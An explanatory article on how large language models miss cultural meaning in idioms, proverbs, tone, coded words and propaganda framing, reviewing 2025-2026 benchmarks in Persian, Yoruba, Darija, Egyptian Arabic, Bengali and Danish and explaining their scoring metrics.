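# Cultural Blind Spots in Large Language Models: Idioms, Tone, Framing and Local Propaganda

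## What does it mean for a model to miss a cultural meaning?

A large language model has a cultural blind spot when it reads the words of a text correctly but misses what they convey to the people the text was written for. It may not register that a proverb mocks its target, that an innocent-looking word stands for a minority, or that a news story repeats a line local readers have seen many times before. These gaps matter most where models judge texts on other people's behalf, as in content moderation. Seward, Wasserman and colleagues write in *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* that, in Africa, moderation from abroad or by machine copes badly with harmful content that draws on local idiom and context.

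Suppose a news article in Farsi blames Iran's economic troubles wholly on foreign sanctions, in politically charged language. *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, 2026) compares two rationales, the written reasons that a person or model gives for a judgement about a text. According to the generic rationale, the article is problematic and speculative if it offers no verified economic data. According to the locally informed one, the article blames complex domestic problems on foreign actors alone, which leans on a "familiar geopolitical scapegoat" and draws attention away from domestic policy.

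Both rationales are illustrations from a March 2026 research proposal, not test results. They show the improvement that expert review and better prompting are meant to produce. One is labelled "Baseline Output", but the proposal calls the contrast hypothesised and reports no measurements.

The example is still useful because we can work out what would happen if an article supplied the missing data. There was plenty to cite in October 2026. *Officials trade blame as Iran's economy sinks deeper* (Sinaiee, 2026) reported year-on-year inflation of almost 90 percent and a naval blockade that had severely constrained oil exports on top of US sanctions. Sinaiee was writing for Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster abroad that is critical of the government. An article could report all of this accurately, fully meeting the generic rationale's objection, and still not mention domestic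 policy. This is implicit framing, which steers a reader's judgement through what a text selects, stresses or leaves out, without stating the judgement. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani calls the generic answer a culturally misaligned rationale, meaning a fluent reason that rests on generic assumptions and misses what matters in the local context.

The local rationale also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the word "wholly". A model that learned to treat every mention of sanctions as scapegoating would flag accurate reporting along with the propaganda. Iranians also disagree about the causes of the price rises. In Sinaiee's account, a hardline lawmaker, Nadergholi Ebrahimi, attributed no more than 25% of the recent rises to the war and accused the government's own economic officials of fuelling inflation on purpose. "What a local reader sees" is therefore shorthand for what many informed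 local readers would recognise, including some who would then disregard it.

### Four things to miss, and three ways of missing them

The same quarrel over the Iranian economy contains most of what a model can overlook. Another hardline lawmaker, the economist Hossein Samsami, wrote that the Central Bank takes the enemy's pass and "shoots it into its own goal". A reader needs to know what the expression means to follow this. English has the same football figure, so it causes little trouble here, but idioms and proverbs often have no English equivalent. An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its words, and a proverb is a fixed saying, usually a whole sentence, that carries a lesson or judgement.

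Samsami's line also has a mocking tone, and a model could correctly explain the metaphor as a remark about exchange-rate policy without noticing that it ridicules the bank. Tone includes connotation, the approval, disapproval or neutrality that an expression conveys beyond its meaning. It also includes register, the variety of language that belongs to a situation or group, because a sudden switch of register can be the only sign of irony.

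A model can also miss the history behind a word. Ebrahimi accused the economic officials of "economic sedition", which in English sounds like ordinary political exaggeration. But "sedition" is the usual translation of *fetneh*, Iranian officials' name for the mass protests after the disputed presidential election of 2009. If Ebrahimi used that word, the accusation groups a finance official with people whom the state jailed. A stock image or accusation that gets its force from a community's history in this way is called a trope. A coded word, which is closely related, is an ordinary-looking word that a group uses with a hidden meaning.

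The last kind of cultural meaning is the framing or narrative of a whole text, as in the sanctions article. A propaganda narrative is a story, repeated across many texts for political ends, that assigns blame, threat or virtue. A dictionary doesn't help a model recognize one, and close reading of a single article helps only a little, because the evidence is in the other articles that tell the same story. A model can therefore do well on idioms and badly on narratives, or the reverse.

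A model may not have learned one of these meanings, in which case it gives a wrong or vague answer when asked what a proverb means or what a word alludes to. It may also have learned the meaning but fail to apply it in context. For example, a model might say, when asked, that Iranian state media often blame foreign powers for economic trouble, yet grade the sanctions article on its data alone. Quizzes about cultural facts do not detect this second failure because they explicitly prompt the model to recall the meaning.

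Repeating a narrative is a different failure from missing one in an article. For example, someone asks why Iran's economy is weak, and the model replies in its own voice that sanctions are the whole cause. The same model might be able to label that claim as propaganda in someone else's text, so a good score at spotting narratives is poor evidence that a model will not repeat them.

### Why manipulation depends on the audience

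Much research on false and manipulative news uses a vocabulary that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan set out in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. They avoided the phrase "fake news" because they found it too crude for the subject and politicians were already using it against news organisations they disliked. They instead used "information disorder" for false, misleading or harmful information, which their framework sorts by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm, while disinformation is false information that someone shares knowing it is false and meaning harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares in order to harm, often by making private material public.

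The sanctions article doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Each sentence in it may be true, which seems to rule out misinformation and disinformation, and it leaks no secrets. It misleads through how much weight it gives each fact. Even when an article is plainly false, whether it counts as misinformation or disinformation depends on the intentions of whoever shared it, which are rarely clear from the text.

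Wardle and Derakhshan partly address this by studying three elements of any case: the agent who makes or spreads a message, the message itself, and the interpreter who receives it and perhaps acts on it. A language model grading a news article has only the message. First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, a summary of the 2017 work, adds that people sometimes re-share a message with an opposing one attached, so the same words can be propaganda in one feed and ridicule of it in another. The summary also draws on communication scholar James Carey's idea that communication represents shared beliefs as well as transmitting information. On that view, regular readers of the sanctions article learn little from it, but it confirms who the enemy is. A reader who does not share their background will take it for thinly sourced economics.

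Later work has applied this criticism to researchers themselves. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, Wardle (2023) complained that academics were so absorbed in labelling single posts for accuracy and intent that they lost sight of the narratives and identities the posts fit into. In *Combating Disinformation*, Bassi, Fomsgaard and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to detection research, which they say treats information disorder as an anomaly in the content and so obscures the conditions in which such content finds an audience. Their paper won the best-paper award at the May 2026 Information Disorder Workshop, a meeting of language-technology researchers whose organisers count contextual factors as one of the framework's two pillars.

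The clearest practical case is how a model judges sources. Western journalists usually trust a claim more when it comes with a verifiable source. But Kianimoghadam Jouneghani points out that in a state-controlled press, the official source may itself carry the propaganda. A model that gives credit for the citation then treats a possible sign of propaganda as a sign of reliability. In Italy, state censorship is rarely the issue, and manipulation tends to lie in how stories frame immigration, European politics or conflicts between the judges and the government. Both observations come from work on the InDor corpus, a collection of news articles in English, Farsi, Italian and Russian. Gemelli, Di Cristina and colleagues built it with contributors from different cultural and professional backgrounds, and they conclude in *Beyond Fake News Detection* (2026) that false and manipulated news takes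 different forms in different cultural settings.

Research on human readers gives some independent support. *Towards the study of world misinformation* (Ronzani, 2025) cites reviews that place more than 80% of misinformation research in the Global North. It also contrasts an experiment in India, where fact-checking interventions failed to reduce belief in false claims, with one in the United States, where similar approaches had worked. The two trials differed in many ways besides culture, so the contrast is a reason not to assume that a method will work elsewhere, but it does not explain the failure in India. Facts, however, do not depend on the audience. Whether oil exports fell last year has the same answer in Tehran and Turin, but readers in the two cities will notice different omissions.

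### Language as a rough stand-in for culture

Most tests of cultural understanding vary the language of the text or of the question, because every text and question has a language that can be changed. Culture is harder to define. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group. The paper calls language a "noisy proxy" for culture but treats the two as closely associated in its analysis, which is a reasonable and common simplification.

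The language a person writes in is an unreliable guide to their culture. Many cultures can share one language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Iranian state media and their fiercest critics abroad both publish in Farsi, so there is no single "Farsi view" of sanctions. Members of a community can also express its views in English.

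People who share a language can judge hate speech differently depending on their country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) uses a dataset of 1,580 English posts, each with one label from each of five countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the same five countries in which annotators disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, and criticises evaluations that use language as a "flat proxy" for a culture.

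Models also seem to equate language with culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) put everyday questions to several models in different languages and found that the choice of language changed the cultural context of the answer. This can both help and hurt a Spanish-speaking user in Oaxaca, since the model may fall back on the cultural context of Madrid.

### How the tests keep score

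Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options, so a score of 60% is weak on a yes-or-no test but respectable on a four-option one.

Accuracy is also misleading when the target is rare. Suppose 20 out of 100 articles carry the scapegoat narrative. One model flags 25 articles, 15 of them correctly, while another flags none.

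| Measure | Flags 25, 15 correctly | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Precision | 60% | undefined |
| Recall | 75% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The useless model's accuracy is only five points lower. Precision is the share of flagged articles that contain a narrative (15 of 25), and recall is the share of articles containing a narrative that were flagged (15 of 20). F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels, "narrative" and "no narrative", so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

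The same arithmetic applies to spans, the passages that a judge marks as problematic. If the judge marks ten words and the model marks twenty that include those ten, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.67. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani plans to score spans by this kind of word overlap. If an article has nothing to mark, the model would score 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything.

All of these scores compare a model with human labels, so it matters how much the humans agree with each other. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected from random labelling, then dividing the result by the largest value it could have. Suppose two judges each call 90 articles in 100 harmless. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 articles.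 If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which indicates much weaker agreement than the raw 88% suggests.

Even people with similar training often disagree about whether something is propaganda. Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues (2024), in *Sina at FigNews 2024*, had ten graduate students of law label 12,000 Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, in Arabic, Hebrew, English, French and Hindi. Average agreement was 80.8% on whether a post was biased and 70.15% on whether it was propaganda. Oh and colleagues object that accuracy and F1 assume a single correct answer. These metrics therefore penalize a model that gives the minority label on a contested post as much as one that misreads the post.

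## Do models understand idioms and proverbs outside English?

Language models can usually pick the correct meaning of an idiom from a list. In tests published in 2026, the strongest commercial models did this for more than 80% of idioms even in languages with little digital text. They did much worse when a speaker meant the words literally, or when they had to explain or translate an expression without being given options.

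*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on MIDI, a set of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. MIDI covers more languages than any of the eight earlier idiom datasets the paper compares it with. Most of its idioms appear both figuratively and literally.

### How native speakers built MIDI

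The team grouped the languages by how much digital text is available for training models. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource. Indonesian, Vietnamese and the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates are medium-resource. The other twelve, including Persian, Tamil, Yoruba and the Arabic of Morocco, Egypt and Syria, are low-resource.

Native speakers with backgrounds in language technology and related fields collected common idioms, about 100 in most languages and 300 in Chinese. At least two native speakers checked each one. The collectors then wrote a sentence using each idiom figuratively and, if it could also be taken literally, a second sentence using it that way. About four in five idioms had a literal use, but none of the Vietnamese ones did. Because the sentences were new, they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

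Each idiom also comes at the end of a three-turn dialogue. OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the dialogues and the answer options, and the native speakers corrected them. In Yoruba, Emirati Arabic and Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra, the drafts were so poor that people rewrote nearly everything, even though the prompt for the figurative dialogues included the idiom's meaning.

The Yoruba phrase *eja n bakan?* shows how the test works. It literally means "fish or crab?", but as an idiom it means "is it positive or negative?" In the literal version of the item, someone buying food has to say which of the two they want with it. The model reads the sentence or dialogue and answers the question "What does the phrase mean?" by choosing among the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning, a wrong figurative meaning and a wrong literal meaning. Random guessing would score 25%. A model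 that knew every idiom but ignored the context would get only the figurative items right and score about 54%.

### The figurative meaning wins too often

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 74.4% overall and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.5%, both with an instruction but no solved examples (zero-shot). Their scores differed widely between the two kinds of use.

| Accuracy (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
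|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, sentences | 65.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2, dialogues | 67.1 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.2, figurative uses | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2, literal uses | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sentences | 67.5 | 89.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, dialogues | 71.2 | 90.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative uses | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal uses | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |

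Across all sentences, GPT-5.2 seems to understand idioms slightly better in low-resource languages (68.5%) than in high-resource ones (65.1%). On figurative uses alone, it does worse in low-resource languages (86.7%) than in high-resource ones (97.0%).

The literal items explain this. They make up 617 of the 1,245 sentences in the high-resource languages (49.6%) and 1,139 of the 2,481 in the low-resource ones (45.9%), and the dialogues have the same split. We can rebuild GPT-5.2's totals by weighting its two kinds of accuracy by these shares:

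- High-resource: 0.504 × 97.0 + 0.496 × 35.2 ≈ 66.4
- Low-resource: 0.541 × 86.7 + 0.459 × 58.9 ≈ 73.9

These are close to the average of its sentence and dialogue scores in each group (66.1% and 72.8%). High-resource languages score 10 points higher on figurative uses but 24 points lower on literal ones. Each kind of use makes up about half the test, so high-resource languages score lower overall. The slightly smaller share of literal items in the low-resource languages affects the totals by only about one point.

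The medium-resource scores of around 90% are also partly due to the mix of items, only a third of which are literal. With an even split, GPT-5.2 would still reach about 87%, because it does unusually well on literal uses in Emirati Arabic and Indonesian. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that medium-resource training text may be cleaner, but this is a guess. The figurative row best shows whether a model has learned a language's idioms, and its scores fall in low-resource languages, as one would expect.

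The low literal scores are more surprising. GPT-5.2 got barely a third of the literal items right in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, although it recognises almost every idiom in those languages. To measure how strongly models lean towards the figurative meaning, the researchers showed them each idiom without context and had them choose between its figurative and literal meanings, both of which were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 89.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 77.4%, and Mixtral 8×7B, an older model from the French company Mistral, 48.9%. Mixtral also had the best literal score of the nine models, at 64.4% against 50.8% for Gemini.

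With no context, the figurative meaning is a sensible default, as people seldom say "kick the bucket" about a bucket. But the strong models often stick to that default even when the context rules it out. Almheiri and colleagues argue that this figurative bias itself harms literal understanding, but their evidence is fairly weak. Gemini favours the figurative meaning much more than GPT-5.2 does, yet their literal scores are less than three points apart. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had no figurative bias at all and got only 38.8% of literal items right. Mixtral also lacked the bias, but it got only 50.8% of figurative items right, so this partly reflects a failure to recognise the idioms.

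Models have the same problem in English. *BRoverbs* (Almeida, Bonás and Santos, 2025) describes DICE, an English benchmark that puts each of 402 idioms in paired literal and figurative sentences. The 13 models tested on it, including GPT-4o, also tended to fall back on the figurative sense.

Some of the literal errors in MIDI probably result from flaws in the test. The native speakers wrote the sentences first and settled the answer options later, while revising the dialogues, so the "correct" literal option sometimes fits the dialogue better than the sentence. Almheiri and colleagues single out Japanese, where people scored 100% on dialogues but only 78% on sentences. The same mismatch complicates their finding that models do better with dialogues (59% on average) than with sentences (54%), because the dialogues have better-fitting options as well as more clues.

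### People and models on the same idioms

Native speakers of nine of the languages averaged 94% on the questions for a random tenth of the idioms. On the same questions, the best proprietary model in each language averaged 81%, and the best open model, meaning one that anyone can download, averaged 72%. Choosing the best model separately for each language raises the proprietary average only slightly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro alone averaged 80%.

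Almost all of Gemini's shortfall against people is on literal uses. It got 95% of figurative items right, against 97% for people, but only 59% of literal ones, against 89%. The gap is clearest in Russian, where Gemini scored 30% on literal items that people found easy (98%). Chinese supplies nearly half of the high-resource idioms but had no human test, so it is harder to tell how many of Gemini's literal errors in Chinese come from the model rather than from unclear items.

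Models fail in quite different ways in Moroccan Arabic and Yoruba. In Moroccan Arabic, people scored 89%, Gemini and GPT-5.2 both scored 62%, and the best open model, Google's Gemma-3 27B, scored 65%. Gemini matched the human score of 95% on figurative uses of idioms, but it often read literal uses as figurative too, and got only 28% of them right where people got 83%.

In Yoruba, people scored 96%, Gemini 89%, and the best open model 23%, slightly below guessing. The open model's low score seems to reflect ignorance of the language more than of its idioms. In a separate run, the researchers gave Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the English meaning of each Yoruba idiom and the dialogue, and it chose correctly only 33.7% of the time. It scored above 90% on that task in most of the other languages. The Yoruba test is also easier for a model that knows the idioms, because only a third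 of them have a literal use.

A tenth of the idioms is about ten per language, so scores for a single language are rough. On the full set, the two best models had opposite results: Gemini scored higher in Yoruba (79.5%) than in Moroccan Arabic (64.8%), while GPT-5.2 scored higher in Moroccan Arabic (70.2%) than in Yoruba (52.2%). A claim such as "models are weak in Yoruba" should therefore specify the model.

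The small open models' scores should be read with more caution. In the main results, Llama-3.1 8B scored 27.6% on sentences in medium-resource languages, which is close to chance. When the same team used it as the starting point for another experiment, it scored 78.6% on those sentences. Qwen-3 4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 30.6% to 61.9% on sentences in high-resource languages between the same two experiments. Differences that big probably come from how the team prompted the models or read their answers. Scores on Yoruba stayed near chance in both experiments, so that result is more believable than most of the other low scores.

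### Knowing the idiom and using the context

Two further tests are meant to separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out. In the memorisation test, the model sees only the idiom and picks its figurative meaning from the usual four options. GPT-5.2 scored 97.8% in high-resource languages and 84.0% in low-resource ones, and Gemini scored 98.8% and 92.5%. The best open model, Gemma-3, fell from 96.4% to 67.3%. So the commercial models have memorised most of these idioms, and the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is mainly a problem for open models.

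In the reasoning test, the model gets the context and the idiom's meaning in English. GPT-5.2 rose to 96.4% overall and Gemini to 98.0%, while the average for all nine models rose from 58.5% on the memorisation test to 74.1%. These results are weaker evidence of strong reasoning in the commercial models than Almheiri and colleagues suggest. Because the prompt contains the meaning, the model only has to find the option that says the same thing in another language, and it could do so without reading the context. The test also covers only figurative uses, as the researchers acknowledge, so it leaves out the one case where strong models fail, when a sentence requires them to set aside a well-known meaning.

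The team also tried to change how models answer by altering their internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They first recorded the activations at the end of prompts that call for reasoning and of prompts that call for recall, and subtracted the second average from the first:

*r* = (average activation on reasoning prompts) − (average activation on memorisation prompts)

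Then, while the model answered a question, they added a small multiple of this difference, *r*, to its activation *h* at one chosen layer. The new activation was *h* + α*r*, with α = 0.1 to push the model towards reasoning and −0.1 to push it towards recall.

The average gains across languages and tasks were small, at around 0.4 points for Llama-3.1 8B and between 0.4 and 0.8 points for Qwen-3 4B, with a maximum of about 1.3 points in low-resource languages. Pushing the models towards recall helped slightly more than pushing them towards reasoning. The researchers conclude that the two abilities are intertwined, because a model must recall an idiom's possible meanings before it can use context to choose among them. A direction computed from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, worked about as well as one computed from the idioms.

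That account of memory and context is plausible, but gains this small are weak evidence for it. The team tried every second layer and reported the best one for each combination of language, task and direction. The worst layers lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average, so some of the improvement may come from selecting whichever layer happened to score highest. In a language with 100 idioms, one point on the memorisation test is a single question. Steering of this kind has very little practical benefit for these models.

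### Persian proverbs, where the literal reading is always wrong

The commercial models did poorly in Persian, a low-resource language in MIDI, with GPT-5.2 scoring 66.0% and Gemini 64.1%. Scores were much higher for Persian proverbs in *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026), where the eight models ranged from 0.903 for Alibaba's QwQ 32B to 0.943 for DeepSeek V3.1. Even GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.920.

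The two tests differ in what counts as a mistake. MasalBench takes 1,000 well-known proverbs from a Persian reference book and puts each in a two-line conversation, where the second speaker answers the first with the proverb. The model has to choose what the second speaker meant, and the wrong options are a literal reading, a plausible but mistaken reading and an irrelevant one. The speaker always means the proverb figuratively, so a strong bias toward figurative readings helps. Models chose the literal and irrelevant options at most 2% of the time each, and most of their errors were plausible misreadings. The meaning of many of the proverbs would also be fairly easy to guess from the first speaker's line.

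Kalhor and Bahrak's second task is harder. The model sees a Persian proverb and two English ones, and must choose the English proverb that means the same. The wrong one resembles the Persian in wording, tone or imagery. DeepSeek R1 scored highest, at 0.793, and Llama 4 Scout lowest, at 0.647. Because guessing gets 0.5 here and only 0.25 in the conversations, the drop is larger than it looks. If we rescale the scores so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, DeepSeek R1 falls from 0.90 in the conversations to 0.59 in the matching task, and Llama 4 Scout from 0.87 to 0.29.

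This may partly show that the models understand the proverbs less well than the first task suggests, since a model that relies on surface imagery will choose the wrong option. But the task also requires knowing the English proverbs and judging which is closer, and Kalhor and Bahrak note that true English equivalents are rare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the 700 pairs, which the two researchers then checked. Some answers are bound to be debatable.

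The Brazilian test BRoverbs ran into the same difficulty. It matches 193 proverbs with short stories in five-option questions, which were checked by hand to make sure only one option was right. A second check covered the questions that at least one of four commercial models had got wrong, about 12% of the total, and led to changes in around 35% of them. When models already do well on a proverb test, a fair share of the remaining "errors" may be flaws in the questions.

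### Explaining an idiom without any options

Multiple-choice tests let a model recognise a meaning it could not have produced. The lowest scores come from a Bengali test that offers no answer choices. In *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*, Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) compiled 10,361 Bengali idioms, each with notes on its meaning, use and cultural background, and tested 30 models on 100 of them. The prompt, in Bengali, asked the model to answer as an ordinary Bengali speaker from Bangladesh and say what the expression meant. Five specialists in Bengali linguistics graded all 3,000 answers from 0 to 5, where 0 was a complete misunderstanding, 1 a purely literal explanation and 5 a precise and complete one.

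Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 238 of 500 points, or 47.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 34.6% and GPT-4.1 27.2%. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models in the test, scored 13.6%. Fifteen Bangladeshi school and university students averaged 83.4% without access to the internet or books.

Sakhawat and colleagues describe these figures as accuracy, but they are shares of points, and the scores on individual idioms are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 38 idioms perfectly and completely misunderstood 46, scoring zero. On the other 16 it averaged three points. So it usually knew an idiom's meaning fully or not at all, and the zeros mean that it invented wrong explanations more often than it read the words too literally. The idioms were given without a surrounding sentence, so the model had no context to help it work out the ones it didn't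 know.

The experts chose 100 idioms that are in common use but have subtle or complex meanings, so a model would probably do better on the whole collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have had a slight advantage, because it was one of the models that drafted the dataset's notes for the experts to revise. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between the best model and a group of students.

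*Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors* (Pedersen, Sørensen et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B explained Danish metaphors and idioms far better when the expressions also existed in English. The study used 150 expressions from a Danish dictionary, 100 specific to Danish and 50 shared with English. Two informants confirmed this split by asking English speakers. Each model explained every expression four times, with the question in Danish and in English, and with and without an example sentence. Experts graded the 1,200 explanations from 1 to 4, and GPT-4o mini scored higher than Llama. An example sentence helped a great deal, while asking in English helped only marginally.

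Danes use the verb *sejle*, "to sail", to say that a whole house is a complete mess. GPT-4o mini explained the metaphor as someone steering through life's difficulties with control and confidence, which is nearly the opposite and roughly what an English speaker would guess. Similarly, *mursten*, "brick", means a big, heavy book, but the model took it mainly as something fundamental, apparently by analogy with "cornerstone", though it also mentioned heaviness. Llama sometimes misread the words themselves. A Danish expression for being crazy refers to a fart going round in someone's cap, but Llama changed *fis* ("fart") to *fisk* ("fish") and made up an old belief about fish that got stressed while swimming round in caps.

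A third explanation, that the models had learned the Danish meaning but picked another one, is unlikely because many of the answers contain no trace of it. The models seem to fall back on English when they have not learned the local meaning. This is inferred from the content of the mistakes, since neither company has published its training data. The category "specific to Danish" also included borderline cases such as "diligent as an ant", where English has the bee. The grading was reasonably consistent. After discussing the scale, two experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.857 on whether an explanation was broadly right or wrong. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 are 2024 models. A newer Danish benchmark, *DAMETA* (2026), should allow a more exact count of each kind of error, because it has 900 items with literal and figurative wrong answers written by people.

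### Translating Moroccan idioms

Translation tests understanding in another way, because the translator has to decide whether to carry over the words or the meaning. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark for this in Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco. In Darija, "the bird flew away from him" means that a man has lost his mind. The benchmark has 423 idioms, metaphors and proverbs on their own and 1,801 items in context. Nineteen systems translated them into English, and all but the three dedicated translation systems also chose between a literal and a figurative translation, a task where guessing gets 50%.

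Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded how well each translation kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a sample of 380 translations, its grades correlated well (0.82) with the average ratings of three native speakers, though it scored the best systems slightly higher than they did. GPT-4.1 led with 3.13 for expressions on their own and 3.82 in context, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.96 and 3.68. The best open model, Atlas-Chat 27B, which is adapted to Darija, scored 2.37 and 2.87. Context helped nearly every system, as it did on Kinayat, an earlier set of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms.

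R'baiti and colleagues then repeated both tasks with six solved examples in the prompt. The results in context changed as follows.

| | Translation grade, no examples | Translation grade, six examples | Right choice, no examples | Right choice, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.68 | 4.23 | 66.5% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.18 | 3.89 | 57.9% | 98.2% |

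None of the six examples contained an expression from the test, so the models can't have learned from them what any of the idioms meant, but they could learn which kind of translation the researchers wanted. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet must therefore already have been able to tell the figurative translation from the literal one, and their first scores mostly reflect uncertainty about the task. For expressions on their own, Sonnet had scored 39.5% without examples, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it took the literal translation to be the correct one.

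Opus showed the opposite pattern, but this is probably not a failure of understanding either. With six examples, it wrote the best translations of isolated expressions, graded 3.84, but scored 50.36% when choosing between two translations of the same expressions. Three much weaker models also scored exactly 50.36%. Identical scores so close to half suggest that all four models gave the same answer letter almost every time.

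The researchers also read 100 translations that GPT-4.1 made without examples, and judged 57 correct and 43 too literal. Strong models make the opposite error in MIDI, where they read too many phrases as figurative. Much of the difference seems to come from the task, because a model tends to favour an idiom's figurative meaning when asked what a phrase means, but to stay close to the words when asked to translate a sentence. The two tests used different models, though, and no one has yet run the same model on both.

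Literal translations sometimes work. One Darija sentence says a man is covering the sun with a sieve, meaning that he is trying to hide something obvious. GPT-4.1 kept the image and translated the rest as "Everyone knows the truth." R'baiti and colleagues consider this too literal, but most English readers would understand it, though they would have more trouble with a literal translation of the idiom about the man whose bird flew away.

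## Can models tell mockery from praise?

In Nigerian Pidgin, "You don try well well" praises years of effort when said to a new graduate, but it is a bitter rebuke when said to a mechanic who has just returned a car still faulty for the third time. Achi (2026) uses this example in *The Register Gap* to argue that models fail on Nigerian speech because they misjudge the situation rather than mistranslate the words.

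Tone is harder to read than meaning, partly because the words themselves often don't show it. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, point out that no keyword always signals sarcasm, and that "Yeah, right" can express agreement or dismissal. Tone also depends on who may say what to whom. Friends can insult each other affectionately, and a compliment from a rival can be a threat. A model that has learned what an idiom means still has to work out the tone each time from the speaker, the listener and the occasion.

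Models have a mixed record of telling mockery from praise. The best of 22 models correctly judged the connotation of Egyptian idioms about 86% of the time, counting only idioms on which three native speakers all agreed. Five models handled Iranian ritual politeness about as badly as foreigners did when the scenario was in English, but much better when it was in Persian.

### Does an Egyptian idiom approve or disapprove?

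Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Understanding*, built the Kinayat dataset from a 1949 book of Egyptian idioms. They tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on it, on 198 proverbs from across the Arab world, and on 394 English ones. In the first task, the models chose between two explanations of each expression. In the second, they chose which of two idioms belonged in a gap in an Egyptian sentence. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

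| Accuracy (%) | English proverbs | Arabic proverbs | Egyptian idioms | Idiom for a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 90.86 | 86.57 | 76.29 | 64.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.43 | 98.48 | 94.15 | 85.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.40 | 97.98 | 96.62 | 83.33 |
| GPT-4o | 96.19 | 97.98 | 94.15 | 84.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.55 | 74.75 | 57.54 | 54.00 |

On average, the models did best on English proverbs and worst on Egyptian idioms, and so did most of the weaker models individually. Attia and colleagues describe this ranking as consistent, but the three strongest models did better on Arabic proverbs than on English ones and recognised the right explanation of nearly every Egyptian idiom.

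All of the models did worse at fitting an idiom to a situation than at choosing its explanation. On 150 of the more familiar idioms, their average score fell 14 points, from 78.52% for choosing the explanation. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by ten points. This matters for tone because choosing an idiom requires knowing who would say it and about whom.

Some of the drop may come from the wrong options, though. In the first task, GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations, and a few were easy to dismiss. For example, an Egyptian idiom about fastening something to a man's collar means pinning an accusation on him, but GPT-4.1's wrong explanation was that he put the thing in his shirt pocket so as not to lose it. In the second task, a native speaker chose each wrong idiom to be plausible. That task also has no human score, so it is hard to know whether some of the blanks would accept either idiom.

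GPT-4.1 also drafted the 150 sentences from each idiom and its explanation, and a native speaker changed 77 of them. Some changes were small dialect adjustments and others were complete rewrites. None of the unchanged drafts described a woman in the third person, and many of the sentences were about work. Not every change corrected an outright mistake, but even with the explanation, the model used the idiom acceptably and naturally only about half the time.

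A third task tested tone directly by asking models to label expressions as positive, negative or neutral. Three native speakers also labelled them, and Attia and colleagues tested the models only on the items where all three agreed, which were 104 of the 150 idioms and 105 of the 198 proverbs. Random guessing would get about a third right. The models averaged 50% on the idioms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on them with 85.58%, but scored 74.04% on the proverbs.

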